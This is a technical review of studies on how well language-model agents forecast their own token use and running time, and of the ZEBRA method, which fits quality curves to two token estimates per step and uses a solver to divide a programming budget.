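Ouyang and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer models and asked for a range as well as a single estimate. On 144 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4's estimates before starting were off by an average of 152,000 tokens. Its median run used between 245,000 and 315,000 tokens, depending on the software that ran the agent, so the average error was roughly 50% to 60% of a typical run.

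Guessing the median token use of past runs for every task gave an average error of 179,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 inspected the code before making its forecasts, but their average error was only 15% lower. The comparison is slightly unfair to the model, because it didn't have the records of earlier runs used to calculate the median. But anyone who runs an agent regularly has such records and can use them for free.

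A predictor trained on past runs also had little advantage before a run started. Its average error on the same tasks was 144,000 tokens. Across all the models and kinds of task that Ouyang and colleagues tested, it was on average about 2% worse at this stage than the best of the other methods. It became more accurate than the others only once the agent had started working.

### Why agents are harder to forecast

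Because an agent rereads its whole conversation with every call, the number of input tokens a file adds depends on when the agent opens it. If the agent opens a 5,000-token file at the third of 21 calls, the file is part of the input for the remaining 18 calls and adds 90,000 input tokens. If it opens the file at the eighteenth call, only three calls remain and the file adds 15,000. A forecaster therefore needs to know which files the agent will read and how much work will follow.

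If the first call reads *L* tokens and each call adds *g* tokens to the conversation, the total input over *N* calls is

N · L + g · N(N − 1) / 2

The second part grows with the square of the number of calls if each call adds about the same number of tokens, so a modest error in the predicted number of calls causes a larger error in the token estimate. Bai and colleagues describe the growth of input as exponential, which would be faster.

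If the first of 21 calls reads 5,000 tokens and each later call reads 700 more than the one before, the run reads 252,000 tokens in total. That is close to GPT-5.4's median in one of the two set-ups that Ouyang and colleagues used. The table shows how underestimating the number of calls, the tokens added per call, or both affects a forecast that gets the starting length right.

| | Calls | Tokens added per call | Total input tokens | Share of actual input |
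|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual run | 21 | 700 | 252,000 | 100% |
| Too few calls | 14 | 700 | 133,700 | 53% |
| Too little added per call | 21 | 500 | 210,000 | 83% |
| Both errors | 14 | 500 | 115,500 | 46% |

A forecast that underestimates the number of calls by a third misses almost half of the input. The second error alone would make the forecast only 17% too low, but together the two errors bring it below half of the actual total.

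Output doesn't compound in this way, because the model writes each token only once. If it writes 120 tokens per call, it writes 2,520 in 21 calls. A forecast based on 14 calls would be 1,680, which is a third too low, just like the forecast of calls. This helps explain why most models in the study by Bai and colleagues predicted output better than input. But input made up 99% of GPT-5.4's tokens on the software repairs, so an accurate output forecast is little help in predicting the total.

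The wording of the prompt may have added to the underestimates. Bai and colleagues told the agents to estimate the input tokens for exploring the code, debugging, making changes and testing. They defined input as everything sent to the model but didn't mention that each call resends the earlier conversation. An agent that counted each file once would miss most of the input. The totals alone don't show whether the agents made this mistake or expected too few calls. Asking agents for the number of calls and the tokens added per call, then calculating the total with ordinary software, would distinguish the two errors.

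### Forecasts of running time

Models tend to overestimate how long they will take, even though the agents in the token study underestimated their token use. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three recent models how many minutes they would need for each of 222 tasks, ranging from exam questions to automated research. They then timed a separate run of each task with no limit. The median forecast was 15 minutes for all three models.

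| Model | Median running time | Forecasts that were too high | Typical error | Average ratio of forecast to actual time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 minutes | 83% | factor of 3.8 | about 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 minutes | 66% | factor of 2.9 | 1.4 |
| Fable 5.1 | 13 minutes | 63% | factor of 2.6 | 1.3 |

The forecasts rose with the actual length of the task. When running time doubled, the forecast rose by a factor of about 1.9 for Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.2 for GPT-6 Astra. The token forecasts that Bai and colleagues collected rose much less steeply, but their tasks were all software repairs, which are harder to tell apart than an exam question and a research project. Dividing GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts by three would remove much of its error. A similar correction would help the other two models less, because their forecasts are too high for some tasks and too low for others.

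GPT-6 Astra was much better at following a time limit than at forecasting its own running time. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told it how long to work, its running time typically differed from the request by a factor of 1.18, though in some runs it achieved this by finishing early and waiting until the time was up. Similarly, in the word-count test, GPT-4 was far better at writing to its own estimate than at predicting the length of an unrestricted reply.

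It is unclear why the errors run in opposite directions. The models may base their time estimates on how long people take. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) found that estimates before a task were four to seven times too long, and models often predicted minutes for work that took seconds. Models can't draw on human experience in the same way to estimate token use. Rereading a conversation probably also adds much less to the running time than to the token count, since servers can cache the text. Whatever the cause, a planner can't convert a time forecast into tokens at a fixed rate and expect the errors to stay the same.

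### Using forecasts as early warnings

Bai and colleagues base their suggestion that coarse forecasts could serve as warnings on these correlations, and they did not test a warning system.

The correlations imply that such a system would do better than chance but miss most of the token-heavy tasks. Suppose a provider flags the 100 tasks out of 500 with the highest forecasts. With a correlation of 0.39, and assuming that forecasts and actual use follow bell curves, about 38 of the flagged tasks would be among the 100 that use the most tokens, compared with 20 under random flagging. About 62 of the 100 most token-heavy tasks would start without a warning. At the correlations Bai and colleagues found without the worked example, only 25 to 29 of the 100 warnings would be right.

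A person's judgment might do at least as well. SWE-bench Verified includes experts' estimates of how long each task would take a professional developer. Bai and colleagues found a Kendall correlation of 0.32 between these estimates and token use, which they call a weak link. Of the tasks that experts expected to take less than 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. Of the tasks rated at over an hour, 11.1% used fewer tokens than the average task in the shortest group.

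However, Kendall correlations are usually lower than Pearson correlations for the same data. For values that follow bell curves, a Kendall correlation of 0.32 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.48, which is higher than any model achieved. The comparison is rough because the researchers sorted the experts' ratings into only three groups. Still, it suggests that the models' forecasts added little to what an experienced developer could say about token use, although most new tasks have no expert rating.

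To be useful as a warning, a forecast also has to cost much less than the task. GPT-5.2's forecasts cost less than 6% as much as the task, so a provider could afford one for every task. Claude Sonnet 4.5's cost 32% as much. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code so thoroughly that a forecast cost more than twice as much as the repair.

Warnings triggered at a fixed amount, such as 2 million tokens, are harder to get right than warnings for the highest forecasts in a group. Underestimates would let many large tasks through without a warning, and they do more damage when several tasks share a budget, as a later section describes. Multiplying every forecast by the same factor would not fully solve the problem, because the shortfall grows with the size of the task. Suppose a model forecasts 400,000 tokens for a task that uses 800,000, and 500,000 for one that uses 3 million.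 Doubling both forecasts corrects the first but raises the second only to 1 million, which is still too low to trigger a warning.

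## Turning two token estimates into a quality curve

A planner can't work out from a forecast of a task's token use how much quality it would lose by using fewer tokens. For that, it needs a quality curve for each task or step. *ZEBRA* (Hamri and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gets an approximate curve by asking a language model for two points on it. The system divides a fixed sum of money among the four steps of a programming job: planning, breaking the plan into subtasks, writing the code, and refining it. Before the work starts, a model called the controller estimates how many output tokens each step needs to reach about 50% and about 90% of its potential quality. An ordinary algorithm, called the solver, then calculates how to divide the money.

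### What the controller estimates

The prompt gives the controller the task, the models' prices, the total budget and a one-line description of each step. It describes the 50% point as "basically acceptable output" and the 90% point as near-optimal. Both estimates must include any repeated passes. The controller replies with numbers only, so it can't write out any reasoning first. In the main experiments, the controller was an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is far weaker than current models.

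The controller also gives each step a number *a* between 0 and 1. Hamri and Talgam-Cohen define *a* as the highest quality the step can reach, but in their prompt they call it "criticality" and ask how critical the step is for the task. They add that steps with a low *a* are cut first when money is tight. The answers are therefore closer to importance weights than to quality forecasts. Such weights can help divide the budget, but an *a* of 0.6 doesn't mean the model expects the step to reach 60% quality.

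### From two points to a curve

The expected quality of a step after *x* tokens is

f(x) = a · (1 − e^(−bx))

The curve rises fastest at the start and flattens as it approaches its ceiling, *a*. The rate *b* sets how quickly it gets there. Each of the two token estimates implies a value for this rate:

b_basic = ln 2 / n_basic and b_great = ln 10 / n_great

Hamri and Talgam-Cohen take their geometric mean, the square root of their product. The curve passes through both points only if n_great is about 3.3 times n_basic, the ratio of ln 10 to ln 2. If the controller's estimates are 400 tokens for n_basic and 3,000 for n_great, the fitted curve reaches 37% of the ceiling at 400 tokens and 97% at 3,000.

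The geometric mean also discards information, because *b* depends only on the product of the two estimates. A step with estimates of 800 and 1,500 tokens gets the same curve as one with 400 and 3,000, even though the estimates imply that the first step improves suddenly and the other gradually. The second question still helps average out errors in the answer to the first, but it doesn't affect the shape of the curve.

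The budget is in dollars, so the system converts the rates from tokens to dollars using the price of the model that runs each step. Refinement uses GPT-4o, which costs about 16.7 times as much as the model used for the other three steps. The published rates match a conversion that uses only the output price, so the curves leave out the cost of each step's input. This would matter much more for the coding agents in the previous section, whose costs came mostly from input.

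### How the solver divides the budget

Since the next tokens should always go where they add most, the solver looks for the division at which one more token, or one more cent, would add the same amount of quality to every step that receives any budget. The gain from the next unit of spending is *a · b · e^(−bx)*. Setting this equal to a common value λ, which acts as a price for using the budget, gives

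x = (1/b) · ln(ab/λ)

or zero if even the first unit would gain less than λ. The solver tries a value of λ and adds up the resulting amounts. If the total is over budget it raises λ, and if the total is under budget it lowers λ, halving the search range each time. Because each curve only gets flatter, the result is the best possible division for those curves.

The next table works through an invented example, not one from ZEBRA, with two steps and 2,000 tokens.

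| | Step A | Step B |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling *a* | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Tokens for about 50% | 200 | 1,000 |
| Tokens for about 90% | 700 | 3,500 |
| Rate *b*, per 1,000 tokens | 3.38 | 0.68 |
| Best division of 2,000 tokens | 630 | 1,370 |
| Share of ceiling reached | 88% | 60% |
| Best division if both steps need twice the tokens | 930 | 1,070 |

If steps A and B each have 1,000 tokens, another 100 would add about 0.006 to A's quality and 0.030 to B's, so tokens should move from A to B. When A has 630 tokens and B has 1,370, one more token adds the same amount of quality to either step.

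Suppose both steps need twice as many tokens as the controller estimated; the coding agents also underestimated. The best division would be about 930 to 1,070, but the division based on the controller's estimates, 630 to 1,370, loses only about 3% of the quality achievable with 2,000 tokens. If only step B needs twice the tokens, the loss is well under 1%. Near the best division, the steps gain almost equally from extra tokens, so moving some from one step to the other barely changes the quality.

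The forecast of total quality is much more sensitive to errors in the token estimates. The original curves predict a combined quality of 1.07 for the two steps, but if both need twice the tokens, the planned division delivers 0.73. A planner could therefore divide a budget almost perfectly and still be badly wrong about whether the job was worth funding. The division also becomes more sensitive to errors when the budget is tight. With 600 tokens and the same doubling error, the solver would give A about 400 and B about 200, when it would be best to give all 600 to A. This mistake would lose about 8% of the attainable quality.

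Adding the steps' qualities together assumes that good work in one step can make up for poor work in another. Hamri and Talgam-Cohen also test a version that multiplies them, so that one weak step lowers the quality of the whole job. It uses the factor 1 − a·e^(−bx), which starts at 1 − a rather than zero so that the solver can still skip an unimportant step. The same search works after taking logarithms. In the example above, this version would split the 2,000 tokens about 550 to 1,450, with more going to the step further from its ceiling.

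ZEBRA includes a real case, a programming problem about rearranging a row of trophies. The budget was about 1.8 cents, and these are the controller's estimates and the solver's division in one run of the additive version:

| Step | Tokens for 50% | Tokens for 90% | *a* | Budget, cents | Predicted share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 300 | 600 | 0.8 | 0.12 | over 99% |
| Break into subtasks | 400 | 800 | 0.7 | 0.14 | over 99% |
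| Write code | 800 | 1,500 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 99% |
| Refine | 600 | 1,200 | 0.6 | 1.28 | 85% |

Refinement got 72% of the money despite having the lowest *a*. On the estimated curves, the three cheap steps came close to their ceilings for about half a cent in total, which left the rest for refinement, the step that used the expensive model. Much of this split therefore comes from model prices, which are known exactly, rather than from the controller's judgment.

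### Checking the curves against results

Hamri and Talgam-Cohen could check only the refinement curve directly, because their tests could not score a plan or a list of subtasks by itself. They measured the gain from refinement as the final code's score minus the score before refinement. They sorted tasks into three difficulty tiers by the system's average score with no budget, then divided the runs in each tier into ten equal groups by refinement spending. They compared each group's average gain with the controller's curve. The gains were close to the curve in all three tiers, with good agreement above about 1.5 cents, but the curve was slightly too high for the groups that spent least.

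This supports the general shape of the curve but not the individual estimates. The researchers rescaled the curve so that its plateau matched the average gain in the three highest-spending groups, so the check could not show whether *a* was right. They also used the average rate for each tier, which ranged only from 109 to 131 per dollar, so the check did not test whether the controller could distinguish a task that needs 500 tokens of refinement from one that needs 2,000.

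The agreement was also best in a range that tight budgets seldom reach. When the total budget was half of normal spending, the additive version of the solver gave refinement 0.8 cents on average. In the trophy problem, other ways of dividing the money gave refinement 0.7 to 0.9 cents. The logs of one run of each show that GPT-4o ran out of tokens partway through rewriting the code. The broken versions passed 7 to 19 of the 182 tests, so the system kept the unrefined code. The fitted curve would have predicted 65% to 74% of refinement's ceiling for that money, but the money bought no improvement. With about 1.3 cents, the model finished its rewrite.

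A second check tested the assumption that more spending never lowers quality. Across 18,000 runs, higher spending on the same task went with higher scores in every tier. But each run received the score of its best version, so an extra round of refinement could not lower it. The check does not confirm the curve's shape either, because a rising straight line would also fit results that stay flat and then jump.

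Other checks in ZEBRA add noise to the curves or swap them between tasks. These checks test how much the estimates help the allocation, not whether the token counts are right. Hamri and Talgam-Cohen acknowledge that they can't measure the controller's bias directly, because they observe only the quality of the whole job.

### Measured curves

Several studies have measured how accuracy changes with the number of reasoning tokens, and some of their results fit ZEBRA's curve well. *Keep, Customize, or Exit* (2026) also fits a saturating exponential, and finds that accuracy levels off much sooner on elementary word problems than on competition mathematics. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) uses the same formula with an added error term. Its curve reaches half its ceiling at about 700 tokens and 90% at about 2,300.

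Diminishing returns are also clear in *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025), which covers a model that answers exam questions with images. Its accuracy was 61.6% with about 1,000 thinking tokens, and each doubling raised it, to 67.7%, 72.3%, 75.2% and then 76.0%. However, the model scored 68.9% with no thinking, which is higher than its scores with about 1,000 or 2,000 thinking tokens. ZEBRA's curve starts at zero and can't represent this case.

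Measurements and assumption differ most at the start of the curve. *The Coupling Tax* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small model, on 1,319 elementary word problems. The model either reasoned at length before answering or answered directly, and a single enforced token limit covered both the reasoning and the answer.

| Token limit | Accuracy with long reasoning | Accuracy answering directly |
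|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3.0% | 50.8% |
| 256 | 18.0% | 87.5% |
| 512 | 56.9% | 93.1% |

With long reasoning, doubling the limit from 128 to 256 tokens multiplied accuracy by six. A curve that starts at zero and only gets flatter can't fit that jump, because doubling the tokens on such a curve can at most double the quality. Direct answers also had a threshold, but a lower one. In a pilot with 200 of the problems, their accuracy was 3% at 32 tokens, 12% at 64 and 54.5% at 128.

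These thresholds arise mainly because the limit cuts off unfinished reasoning. At 512 tokens, 37.4% of the reasoning attempts had finished, and 99.0% of those were correct. Only 31.8% of the unfinished attempts yielded a correct answer. Weighting the two groups by size gives the overall accuracy of 56.9%. The curve therefore largely follows the distribution of solution lengths, and it is steep where many solutions have similar lengths.

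A separate allowance for the answer can remove much of the threshold. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) limits only the thinking, and finds that accuracy on elementary problems is flat from 256 thinking tokens upward. Much of the gap between this result and the 18.0% in the table probably comes from what each limit covers. Nie and colleagues found a similar effect on a harder set of mathematics problems. At a thinking limit of 2,048 tokens, accuracy rose from 55.0% to 67.2% when a separate pass read the unfinished reasoning and wrote the answer. Thresholds are a real concern for ZEBRA because it enforces its allocations by cutting off output, and its steps don't adjust their work to fit.

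### Differences between tasks

Curves also vary between tasks in ways that are hard to guess. *LLM Complexity* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured them for five open models on 12 classic programming problems, which the models had to solve without running code. For each problem, the model wrote a single 16,000-token line of reasoning and was prompted to continue if it stopped early. The researchers cut this reasoning off at budgets from 1,000 tokens upward and asked for an answer each time. Because every budget used the same reasoning, the differences between budgets did not come from random variation between runs. However, the curves describe a model that isn't adapting its work to a limit.

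Sorting a list is computationally easy, while finding numbers in a list that add up to a given total (the subset sum problem) can take time that grows exponentially with the list's length. But for lists of 80 numbers, Nemotron-253B needed more tokens to reach 50% accuracy on sorting than on subset sum. Wu, Yuan and colleagues suggest that sorting takes more tokens because the model has to write out the whole list and can make an error at each number, whereas it can often find a subset by trying a few likely candidates. Longer inputs also didn't always make a problem harder. When the task was to find the four numbers whose sum was closest to a target, accuracy at 10,000 tokens did not fall steadily as the list grew.

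One of their measures, the budget needed to reach 90% of a model's peak accuracy, is close to ZEBRA's second estimate. After they adjusted it for peak accuracy, pairs of models ranked the problems similarly, with an average correlation of 0.77. Curves measured on one model could therefore help rank tasks for another. Difficulty labels would not help, because GPT-4o's ratings of how hard 200 mathematics problems are for people had almost no correlation with difficulty measured from the models' curves.

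Accuracy can fall when a model uses more tokens. *Brief Is Better* (2026) tested a very small model (1.5 billion parameters) on choosing which software function to call. Accuracy rose from 44% without reasoning to 64% with 32 reasoning tokens, then fell to 25% with 256 and 22.5% with 512. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* also reports that models often get worse beyond 1,000 to 3,000 tokens, as they contradict or overwrite correct steps. A controller that gives only the 50% and 90% points can't report such a peak, and the solver would keep adding tokens past it if the budget allowed.

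### Other shapes for the curve

Thresholds can change the best way to divide a budget. Suppose two identical tasks each need 1,000 tokens to produce anything, and the budget is 1,200. A solver using ZEBRA's curve would give each task 600 tokens, and neither would produce anything. Giving 1,000 tokens to one task would complete it.

Wan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shadow Price of Reasoning*, handle this with a curve that stays at zero up to a threshold, rises steeply, levels off and eventually declines. Their solver also looks for a common price λ per token, but equal returns are no longer enough, because the tokens below a task's threshold bring no benefit on their own. The solver therefore gives a task tokens only if their total benefit exceeds their number multiplied by λ. The evidence for the decline is weaker than for the threshold. The researchers sorted a model's answers by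 length, and the longest may have been wrong because the model was already failing to solve the problem, not because it had more tokens.

In *Plan and Budget*, Lin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) instead assume that uncertainty about each part of a question falls as a power of the tokens spent on it. This gives a formula for dividing tokens among the parts, but they judged that estimating its parameters would take too much sampling. In practice, they use fixed schedules that give more tokens to the early parts. ZEBRA avoids the sampling by asking a model for the numbers, which may be wrong.

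The two estimates could support a more flexible curve without any further questions. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, compared five formulas with measured accuracy and found that S-shaped ones predicted held-out results better than a power law that only flattens. One of the five, the Weibull curve, is

f(x) = a · (1 − e^(−(x/s)^k))

With *k* = 1 this is ZEBRA's curve, and with *k* above 1 it is S-shaped. Two points determine both *s* and *k*, so the curve can pass exactly through any pair of estimates. The table compares the results, as shares of the ceiling, for the two steps that ZEBRA can't distinguish.

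| Tokens spent | ZEBRA's curve for both steps | Weibull curve, estimates of 800 and 1,500 | Weibull curve, estimates of 400 and 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 21% | 5% | 37% |
| 400 | 37% | 17% | 50% |
| 800 | 60% | 50% | 65% |
| 1,500 | 82% | 90% | 78% |
| 3,000 | 97% | nearly 100% | 90% |

The extra flexibility would help only if the ratio between the two estimates reflected a real property of the step. In the trophy problem, the second estimate from the controller, GPT-4o, was exactly double the first for three steps and nearly double for the fourth. Those ratios would imply a marked threshold in every step, but GPT-4o may simply have doubled its first number.

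## Two-point estimates compared with asking for the split directly

A planner could skip the quality curves and ask a model how to divide the budget. Hamri and Talgam-Cohen compared this direct allocation with ZEBRA, in which the model estimates tokens and a solver divides the money. ZEBRA's divisions produced better code, mainly on harder tasks and under tighter budgets. It is less clear which part of ZEBRA caused the improvement.

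### The experiment

The tasks were 150 programming problems from APPS, a public collection. Every run went through the four steps described in the previous section, with GPT-4o mini handling the first three and GPT-4o the refinement. GPT-4o was also the controller for both methods. Under direct allocation, it replied with a dollar amount for each step instead of token estimates. The allocations were hard limits, and no step could use another step's leftover budget.

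The researchers first ran every task 30 times with no limit, at an average cost of about 2.4 cents per run, and then set budgets at 50% and 80% of each task's own average cost. Each method attempted every task 15 times at each budget. Each run received the score of its best version, from 0 to 1, based on how many tests the code passed. The models never saw the tests.

| Method | Score, 50% budget | Quality retained | Score, 80% budget | Quality retained |
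|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZEBRA, additive solver | 0.526 | 92.0% | 0.561 | 98.1% |
| ZEBRA, multiplicative solver | 0.540 | 94.4% | 0.558 | 97.5% |
| Direct allocation | 0.504 | 88.1% | 0.539 | 94.3% |
| No limit | 0.572 | 100% | 0.572 | 100% |

Both solver variants beat direct allocation at both budgets, and all four differences were statistically significant. At the tight budget, direct allocation lost 11.9% of the quality achieved with an unlimited budget, while the multiplicative solver lost about half as much, 5.6%. Scoring the last usable version of the code instead of the best one lowered every score, but the solver still led by 0.025 to 0.035.

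The gain came from tasks on which the system had room to improve. These are the scores at the tight budget, with 50 tasks in each group:

| Tasks | Additive solver | Multiplicative solver | Direct allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.922 | 0.939 | 0.933 |
| Medium | 0.532 | 0.551 | 0.483 |
| Hard | 0.123 | 0.130 | 0.096 |

None of the differences on easy tasks was significant. On medium tasks, 62.7% of the multiplicative solver's runs scored above 0.5, compared with 52.7% for direct allocation. The gain on hard tasks is large in relative terms, but more than 95% of runs scored 0.5 or less with every method. Hamri and Talgam-Cohen also reran the easy tasks with a budget of 30% of their normal cost. The additive solver then had a small but significant lead over direct allocation, 0.927 to 0.912, while the multiplicative solver scored 0.915, about the same as direct allocation.

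### How the methods divided the money

Direct allocation gave about a quarter of the money to writing code and half to refinement, almost regardless of the task or the budget. The solver's divisions varied much more, as refinement's average share of the budget shows:

| Tasks and budget | Additive solver | Multiplicative solver | Direct allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, 30% | 10.7% | 19.3% | 47.3% |
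| Easy, 50% | 30.5% | 45.1% | 45.8% |
| Easy, 80% | 50.9% | 56.7% | 46.4% |
| Medium and hard, 50% | 60.7% | 65.7% | 50.6% |
| Medium and hard, 80% | 71.3% | 71.3% | 50.9% |

At the tight budget, the additive solver gave refinement an average share of 51% across all tasks, and direct allocation gave it 49%. The shares for the other steps were also nearly the same. When Hamri and Talgam-Cohen applied the additive solver's average shares to every task, the score was 0.505, the same as for direct allocation. ZEBRA's advantage therefore came from changing the split from task to task.

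They attribute the changes to task difficulty, but budget size also has a large effect. On the same easy tasks, the additive solver's share for refinement rose from 10.7% to 50.9% as the budget grew. With the curves from the trophy problem in the previous section, cutting the budget from 1.8 cents to 0.6 would reduce refinement's share from 72% to 40%, even with the same task and estimates.

Budget size probably also explains part of the gap between easy and harder tasks. Under the additive solver, refinement received 51% of a task's budget on average but 67% of all the money, so its share must have been larger on tasks with larger budgets. A rule that gives each cheap step a fixed sum and leaves the rest for refinement might capture some of this benefit without estimates for individual tasks. The experiments did not include such a rule.

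### Other tasks and other controllers

Hamri and Talgam-Cohen also tested ZEBRA on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. GPT-4o mini was the controller and also answered the questions from memory in three steps: it gave a first answer, researched sub-questions, and combined the results. At half the normal cost, the additive solver retained 92.4% of the quality reached with an unrestricted budget, and direct allocation retained 82.9%. Direct allocation put 67% of the budget into the first answer and only 11% into combining the results.

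An equal three-way split retained 92.3%, so the solver gained nothing over it. The solver's divisions were close to equal, at about 31%, 39% and 30%. Hamri and Talgam-Cohen argue that ZEBRA found the balanced split without being told that it was right for these questions. That has some value, because an equal split did badly on the programming tasks, scoring 0.488 at the tight budget. But on HotpotQA, ZEBRA cost 46% more than the equal split once the estimates are included.

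Results on two smaller coding sets are similar but weaker. At the tight budget, the multiplicative solver scored 0.967 on 29 tasks from HumanEval, compared with 0.942 for direct allocation. On 23 tasks from CodeContests, both variants scored higher than direct allocation, but the differences could easily be due to chance.

The advantage does not depend on GPT-4o as the controller. Hamri and Talgam-Cohen repeated the tight-budget test on 60 of the programming tasks with two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in that role:

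| Controller | Additive solver | Multiplicative solver | Direct allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.543 | 0.523 | 0.510 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.536 | 0.539 | 0.484 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.529 | 0.536 | 0.508 |

Qwen3.5-9B is a small model, but its estimates were about as useful to the solver as those of the two larger models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is much newer than GPT-4o but did no better at direct allocation. The ranking of the two solver variants changes from row to row, and with GPT-4o it is the reverse of the ranking on all 150 tasks. The difference between the variants in the main results is therefore weak evidence that either way of combining the steps is better.

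### What the solver contributed

To test whether the solver mattered, Hamri and Talgam-Cohen gave GPT-4o the curves fitted to its own estimates and asked it to divide the budget. At the tight budget, it scored 0.498, no better than direct allocation at 0.504. The multiplicative solver scored 0.540 using the same curves.

However, the refinement curve in the published prompt for this test differs from the one the solver used. To allow for GPT-4o's higher price, the solver used a curve that rises 16.7 times more slowly per dollar. The prompt gave the curve without this adjustment and added only a note about the price difference. As printed, the prompt's curves imply that even an equal split would bring every step to more than 99.9% of its ceiling, so they don't indicate that refinement needs more money.

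For the trophy problem, the best split based on the curves in that prompt gives refinement 41% of the budget. GPT-4o gave it 41% on average over 15 runs. With the adjusted curve, the solver would have given it 79%. GPT-4o therefore seems to have used the curves it saw quite sensibly, at least on this problem. If the other prompts had the same form, the test measures the combined effect of the price adjustment and the solver, so the low score can't be blamed on the model's arithmetic alone. Showing the model the adjusted curves would separate the two effects.

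Asking GPT-4o to think step by step before dividing the budget did not improve direct allocation, which scored 0.497 with that prompt. But ZEBRA's prompt also told the controller to think carefully about the difficulty of the specific task and the tokens each step would need. The prompts for direct allocation, with or without step-by-step reasoning, included neither this advice nor the aim of producing the best possible code. With the same advice, a model asked for a split might vary it more from task to task.

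### Language models and knapsack problems

Hamri and Talgam-Cohen chose an outside solver partly because of evidence that language models are poor at optimization. Duchnowski, Pavlick and Koller (2025), in *A Knapsack by Any Other Name*, tested several models on textbook problems, including 150 random knapsack problems with 4 to 24 items, each with a value and a weight.

| Method | Best set found |
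|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 48.0% |
| GPT-4o, with a worked example | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o, writing code that calls a solver | 89.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning in text | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, writing code that calls a solver | 98.0% |
| Taking items in order of value per unit of weight | 75.3% |

The simple rule in the last row beat both models when they worked without a solver. Duchnowski and colleagues read 100 of DeepSeek-R1's failed attempts at the textbook problems and their variants, and in 93 of them the model ran out of tokens before settling on an answer. It often tried as many candidate solutions as it could, which takes too long when there are many combinations.

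These results support having a model describe a problem and leaving the calculation to ordinary software. They are less informative about ZEBRA's problem, which is much easier because money can be divided in any proportion and a split near the best one is usually almost as good. In the knapsack problems, each item was either in or out, and only the exact best set counted as correct.

Guo and Bereyhi (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers*, tested newer models on a more closely matching task, dividing a fixed amount of power among radio channels that each have diminishing returns. The standard solution equalizes marginal gains, as ZEBRA's solver does. The prompts included a hint about the problem's structure and a worked example. o4-mini gave a usable answer about half the time with 90 channels, and Gemini 3 Flash did so more than half the time with up to 170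 channels. With fewer channels, usable answers were often optimal or close to it. The usual mistakes were slightly exceeding the total power or returning a list of the wrong length.

ZEBRA divides money among only three or four steps, so recent reasoning models could probably do the calculation themselves. There is little reason to ask them to, because an ordinary solver takes milliseconds and makes no arithmetic errors. The harder parts for these models are estimating the curves and converting them correctly into money.

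### Thresholds and unspent money

Hamri and Talgam-Cohen published detailed results for the trophy problem, which they chose because ZEBRA did especially well on it. The table gives averages over 15 runs of each method, with a total budget of 1.8 cents.

| Method | Budget for refinement, cents | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 0.45 | 0.336 |
| Direct allocation, step by step | 0.67 | 0.296 |
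| GPT-4o given the curves | 0.73 | 0.314 |
| Direct allocation | 0.91 | 0.327 |
| Additive solver | 1.30 | 0.410 |
| Multiplicative solver | 1.31 | 0.467 |

More money for refinement made no clear difference up to about 0.9 cents, which was often too little for GPT-4o to finish its rewrite. The two variants in the last two rows divided the money almost identically and still differed by 0.057, which shows how much chance matters on a single problem.

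ZEBRA's curves, which the solver used, did not predict this jump. They implied that direct allocation would lose only about 2% of the four steps' combined quality, but it scored 20% to 30% lower than the solver. Combined quality and test scores are different scales, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. Still, the solver seems to have passed the threshold by luck, because it favored refinement on account of GPT-4o's price and the money happened to be enough for a complete rewrite.

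The ban on moving leftover money between steps also hurt direct allocation. Over all 150 tasks at the tight budget, direct allocation spent only 70% of its money, compared with about 80% for the solver. Under direct allocation, breaking the plan into subtasks used 40% of its share and writing the code used 55%, leaving money that refinement could have used.

If each step had passed on its unspent money, direct allocation would have had an average of 0.90 cents for refinement instead of 0.63, and the additive solver would have had 0.91 instead of 0.81. These averages don't show differences between tasks, but they suggest that changing the accounting rule could remove much of the solver's advantage. *MeterRouter* (2026), a method for assigning models to a team of agents, tracks the money left before each agent runs, so the next agent can use whatever the previous one saved. Hamri and Talgam-Cohen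 did not test direct allocation with such a rule.

### How accurate the estimates had to be

Some of ZEBRA's advantage came from estimates for the individual task. On 60 of the programming tasks, the additive solver scored 0.543 with each task's own curves. The score fell to 0.527 when the researchers gave each task another task's curves, and to 0.517 when they reversed the order of the curves among the four steps. Direct allocation scored 0.510 on the same tasks.

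Swapping the curves between tasks removed about half of the lead, and the rest was no longer statistically significant. Each task kept its own budget in this test, so differences in budget size can't explain the drop. GPT-4o's estimates must have contained some useful information about what each task needed.

In other tests, the researchers added random errors to the curves. They averaged GPT-4o's estimates for each task, then changed every ceiling and rate by a random percentage with a standard deviation of 10% or 50%. The errors were independent in one version, while in the other they were correlated, so the controller tended to err in the same direction on every step. The additive solver then divided a tight budget.

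| Size of added errors | Independent errors, 150 tasks | Correlated errors, 60 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.531 | 0.538 |
| 10% | 0.538 | 0.533 |
| 50% | 0.517 | 0.488 |
| Direct allocation, for comparison | 0.504 | 0.510 |

Errors of 10% did no measurable harm. With independent errors of 50%, the solver still beat an equal split, but its lead over direct allocation was no longer significant. Hamri and Talgam-Cohen conclude that ZEBRA's result survives 50% noise, but this is true only of the comparison with an equal split. With correlated errors of 50%, the solver scored lower than direct allocation, though the difference was not quite significant.

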